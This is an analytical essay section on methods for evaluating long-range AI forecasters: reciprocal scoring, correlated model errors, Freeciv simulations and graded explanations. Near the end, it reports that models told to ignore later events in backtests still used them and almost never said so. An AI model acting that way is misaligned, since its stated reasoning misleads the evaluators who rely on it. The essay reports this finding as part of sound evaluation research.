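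But these questions resolved within four weeks. Someone predicting the oil price at the end of the month starts from today's price, as does the panel, so predicting the panel's forecast is almost the same task as predicting the price. Someone forecasting a treaty in 2036 has no current price to start from.

The method is meant for questions that resolve late or never. Karger and colleagues also had two teams of a dozen top forecasters use it to estimate how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change American deaths from COVID-19. No outcome could settle these causal questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, by Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, proposes using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging ways to reduce catastrophic risks.

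Forecasters rewarded for matching one another may all settle on the same wrong answer. Karger and colleagues imagine three people, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century and win a prize only if all three give the same number. They would guess zero with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, and 500 million after serious modelling. If all three say zero, none of them gains by working harder, because anyone who changes their answer alone loses the prize. The proposed remedy is to include someone known to always do the serious modelling, so the others must do it too to match her. This works only if everyone who does the modelling reaches the same answer.

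Scoring long-range forecasters by how closely they match another team's forecast can discourage them from reporting what they believe, because they often expect the other team to disagree. Suppose a forecaster correctly expects the yearly chance of a treaty to keep doubling, and so puts the five-year chance at 51%. If she thinks the other team will assume a constant rate and say 10%, she expects a squared error of 0.17 for reporting 51% and zero for reporting 10%. She can therefore expect a better score if she leaves out her most valuable insight, that the yearly chance will keep doubling.

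Karger and colleagues have a good answer to a milder version of this problem, in which a forecaster finds an obscure article and ignores it because the other team may not have seen it. If each of the other team's 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Fifty runs of one language model are not independent. If they all made the same searches, the chance that all of them would miss the article would be 90%.

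### Agreement about the common cold

Agreement between forecasters proves little about their accuracy. When Astral Codex Ten compared forecasts of whether the rate of colds would halve by 2040, FutureSearch gave 7%, Preseen 8.8%, and a human superforecaster 5 to 10%, depending on how she read the wording. All of them would do very well under reciprocal scoring, but their Brier scores will all be above 0.8 if the rate halves by 2040 and no worse than 0.01 if it doesn't.

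FutureSearch's forecast seems to assume that AI won't greatly speed up medicine, and the other forecasters may share that assumption. Its explanation cites the failed vaccine research, the more than 200 viruses that cause colds, and the difficulty of getting people to use a nasal spray regularly for a mild illness. It concludes that the goal is an extremely high bar "without transformative AI acceleration". Suppose 7% is right without such acceleration, but there is a 30% chance that AI speeds up medicine enough to raise the probability to 40%. The forecast should then be 17%. Most forecasters have underestimated AI progress, so they could easily all have made this mistake.

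The United States also has no routine nationwide count of colds, according to the explanation, so even real progress might be impossible to verify. Two systems could both give a low number because they predict that the data will be missing, even if their predictions about the medicine differ.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured how often language models make the same mistakes. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro forecast 568 resolved Metaculus questions without a search engine. Taking each error as the forecast minus the outcome, Spiro found an average correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors. By the formula for correlated questions, three such forecasters are worth 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent ones. (Spiro gives 1.3.)

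This correlation exaggerates the problem, because two errors on the same question share the same outcome. Suppose two systems choose their probabilities independently and at random, with a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. If half the questions resolve Yes, the correlation between their errors will still be 0.83.

The crowd's forecasts allow a rough correction. On these questions the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084, and the three models averaged 0.175. If the crowd's forecasts were the true probabilities, the models' avoidable error was the difference, 0.091. Spiro's figures imply that averaging the three models would have reduced this error to about 0.066, whereas averaging three forecasters with unrelated errors would have reduced it to 0.030. By this measure, averaging the three models was equivalent to averaging about 1.4 independent forecasters.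 The models shared much of their error, but less than Spiro's term "single oracle" implies.

Some of the shared error probably came from news that none of the models had seen. Current AI forecasters search the web, so their errors on short questions may be less alike. There is much less relevant news to find for a question about 2040, so the systems have to rely on what they learned in training, much of it from the same text.

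Agreement with human forecasters may not independently confirm a model's forecasts either. Before ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users overestimated the chance of Yes on much the same topics as the models do, with a correlation of 0.87. The correlation covers only five topics, but it is consistent with models learning human biases from human writing.

### Simulated worlds

Freeciv is a free strategy game, modelled on Civilization, in which rival nations found cities, discover technologies and fight wars. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to test forecasters because the events they predict happen within hours. In the test that Lee and colleagues describe, computer players play to turn 60. Forecasters then read a report of several hundred lines on each nation's history and predict events up to turn 270. One question is whether a nation called the Komi, with 19 cities at turn 60, will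 have more than 25 at turn 240.

An evaluator can also return to turn 60 of the game and play on from there a hundred times. If the Komi pass 25 cities in 18 of those games, the true chance is about 18%, with a standard error of 4 points. That single question is then enough to distinguish a forecaster who says 18% from one who says 65%. Making the same distinction with real treaties would take about 17 questions and ten years.

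Researchers can also use replays to answer causal questions by copying a saved game, changing one thing and playing on. Lee and colleagues turned one nation into a republic in one experiment and gave a nation 500 gold in another. All nine of the models they examined most closely forecast the altered games better when told about the change than when not told. But in one republic trial, Claude Opus 4.5 still had a Brier score of 0.360, worse than it would have scored by answering 50% every time.

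In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) report a Freeciv result that bears directly on the transfer claim. They asked models to forecast a range of possible values for quantities such as how much gold a nation would have, then compared the models' accuracy with their general capability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index. They did the same with real measles cases in American states from 1928 to 1962. A positive correlation between capability and accuracy means that more capable models forecast better.

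| Forecasts of | Shortest horizon | Longest horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities in Freeciv | +0.67 (30 turns) | −0.42 (210 turns) |
| Measles cases | +0.64 (2 weeks) | −0.41 (20 weeks) |

The more capable models were better at short horizons and worse at long ones. They detected growth more readily and extended it further, so the top of their forecast ranges was much too high when the growth ended. Given figures from Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the rise but still followed the trend, and its middle estimates were about seven million times too high. In simulated data, Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern when growth was exponential before the trend broke. When growth was linear before the break, the more capable models did better.

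Yes-or-no questions don't reveal this kind of error. Suppose a nation has 400 gold and two forecasters give an 80% chance that it will have more by turn 270. One gives a 10% chance of more than 1,000 gold, and the other a 10% chance of more than 10,000. If a war empties the treasury, they get the same Brier score, although the second forecaster was much further off. On Freeciv's yes-or-no questions, more capable models did better overall, with a correlation of 0.45. The quantile questions planned for ForecastBench should reveal such errors in real forecasts.

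This is the best evidence so far that rankings of language models can change with the horizon, but it is limited. The 95% interval for the long-range Freeciv result runs from −0.72 to −0.02. The main measles test gave the models unlabelled numbers. When Merrill and colleagues added one sentence saying that the numbers described a communicable disease, the correlation at 20 weeks shrank from −0.50 to −0.08 among the 23 models they could compare. The reversal may not apply to treaty forecasters, who know what they are forecasting and give a single probability. It is more directly a warning about forecasts of AI companies' revenue, which has grown fast and could stop growing.

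The assumptions needed to apply Freeciv results to the real world depend on the question. Alexander points out that the game can be easier to forecast than the real world as long as the gaps between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasting are similar in both. Results about horizons need a stronger assumption, that accuracy declines over turns as it does over years, and nobody knows how many turns correspond to a year. The game also has fixed rules and computer players that follow set routines, while real governments adapt and sometimes act in ways that no set of rules covers.

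Lee and colleagues compared 30 models' rankings in the game with their rankings on ForecastBench's dataset questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead, 0.17 at 150 turns and 0.48 at 210. The low correlation at 150 turns may mean little, because the nine main models averaged 0.287 there, again worse than always saying 50%. ForecastBench's scores also come mostly from short horizons, so they can't confirm a long-range ranking. The measles result is better evidence that we can learn something about the world from the game, because the researchers found the reversal first in Freeciv and then in real data.

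An evaluator could also use a simulated world to test the skill claim, by removing the latest turns from the report and measuring whether the loss of accuracy shrinks as the forecast horizon grows.

### Grading the reasoning

An evaluator can also judge the reasoning behind a forecast. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, GPT-4o searched 55,463 explanations from the US intelligence community's forecasting tournaments of 2011 to 2015 for sixty features, such as statistical reasoning, oversimplification and extreme confidence. A statistical model then combined the features into a grade. Grading cost less than a cent per explanation.

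A forecaster's average grade correlated at 0.55 with her accuracy that season. Her accuracy in the previous season correlated more strongly, at 0.70, but the grade doesn't require a track record, and nobody has one on ten-year questions about AI. The grades also correlated with accuracy, at 0.46, in a separate set of forecasts from 2025 with different people and questions.

In the original tournament, ratings from fellow human forecasters correlated only 0.07 with the accuracy of individual forecasts, compared with 0.23 for the grades on the same explanations. The raters strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. On the 2025 forecasts, however, human ratings predicted individual accuracy slightly better than the grades did.

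Grading explanations is better for finding weak forecasters than for choosing between strong ones. Accuracy rose three times as much across the bottom third of grades as across the top third. The leading AI forecasters probably all write competent explanations, so their grades may barely differ. The evidence is also limited to explanations written by people, on questions that resolved within weeks or months.

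A language model's explanation may also leave out what produced its forecast. In backtests, models told to ignore later events still used their knowledge of them and almost never mentioned doing so. In explaining its cold forecast, FutureSearch considers past failures and breaks the problem into steps. The explanation would probably get a good grade whether the right answer was 7% or 17%.

### The designs compared

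The table includes both the designs that use real outcomes or later forecasts and the substitutes for them. Only the locked archive can fix the lack of coverage, because it alone scores real long-range forecasts of every kind of event.

| Design | Time to first results | Claims it can test | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked archive | One year, and five or more for long-range scores | Coverage and transfer, and skill if systems enter with and without search | Systems are obsolete before their long-range scores arrive |
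| Milestones | One to five years | Skill, in part | A forecaster can be right about the milestone and wrong about what it implies |
| Conditional questions | Months to years | Skill, in part | Most conditions never come true, so most forecasts never resolve |
| Comparison with a later crowd forecast | One to two years | Transfer, provisionally | Forecasters who share the crowd's mistakes score well |
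| Consistency checks | Hours | Skill, in part | A consistent forecaster can be wrong about every rate |
| Reciprocal scoring | Days to weeks | Transfer, if the other group is right | Forecasters earn more by matching a mistaken consensus than by correcting it |
| Simulated worlds | Hours to days | Skill and transfer, within the simulation | Results may not carry over to a world without fixed rules |
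| Graded explanations | Hours | Skill, in part | A good explanation can accompany a bad forecast |
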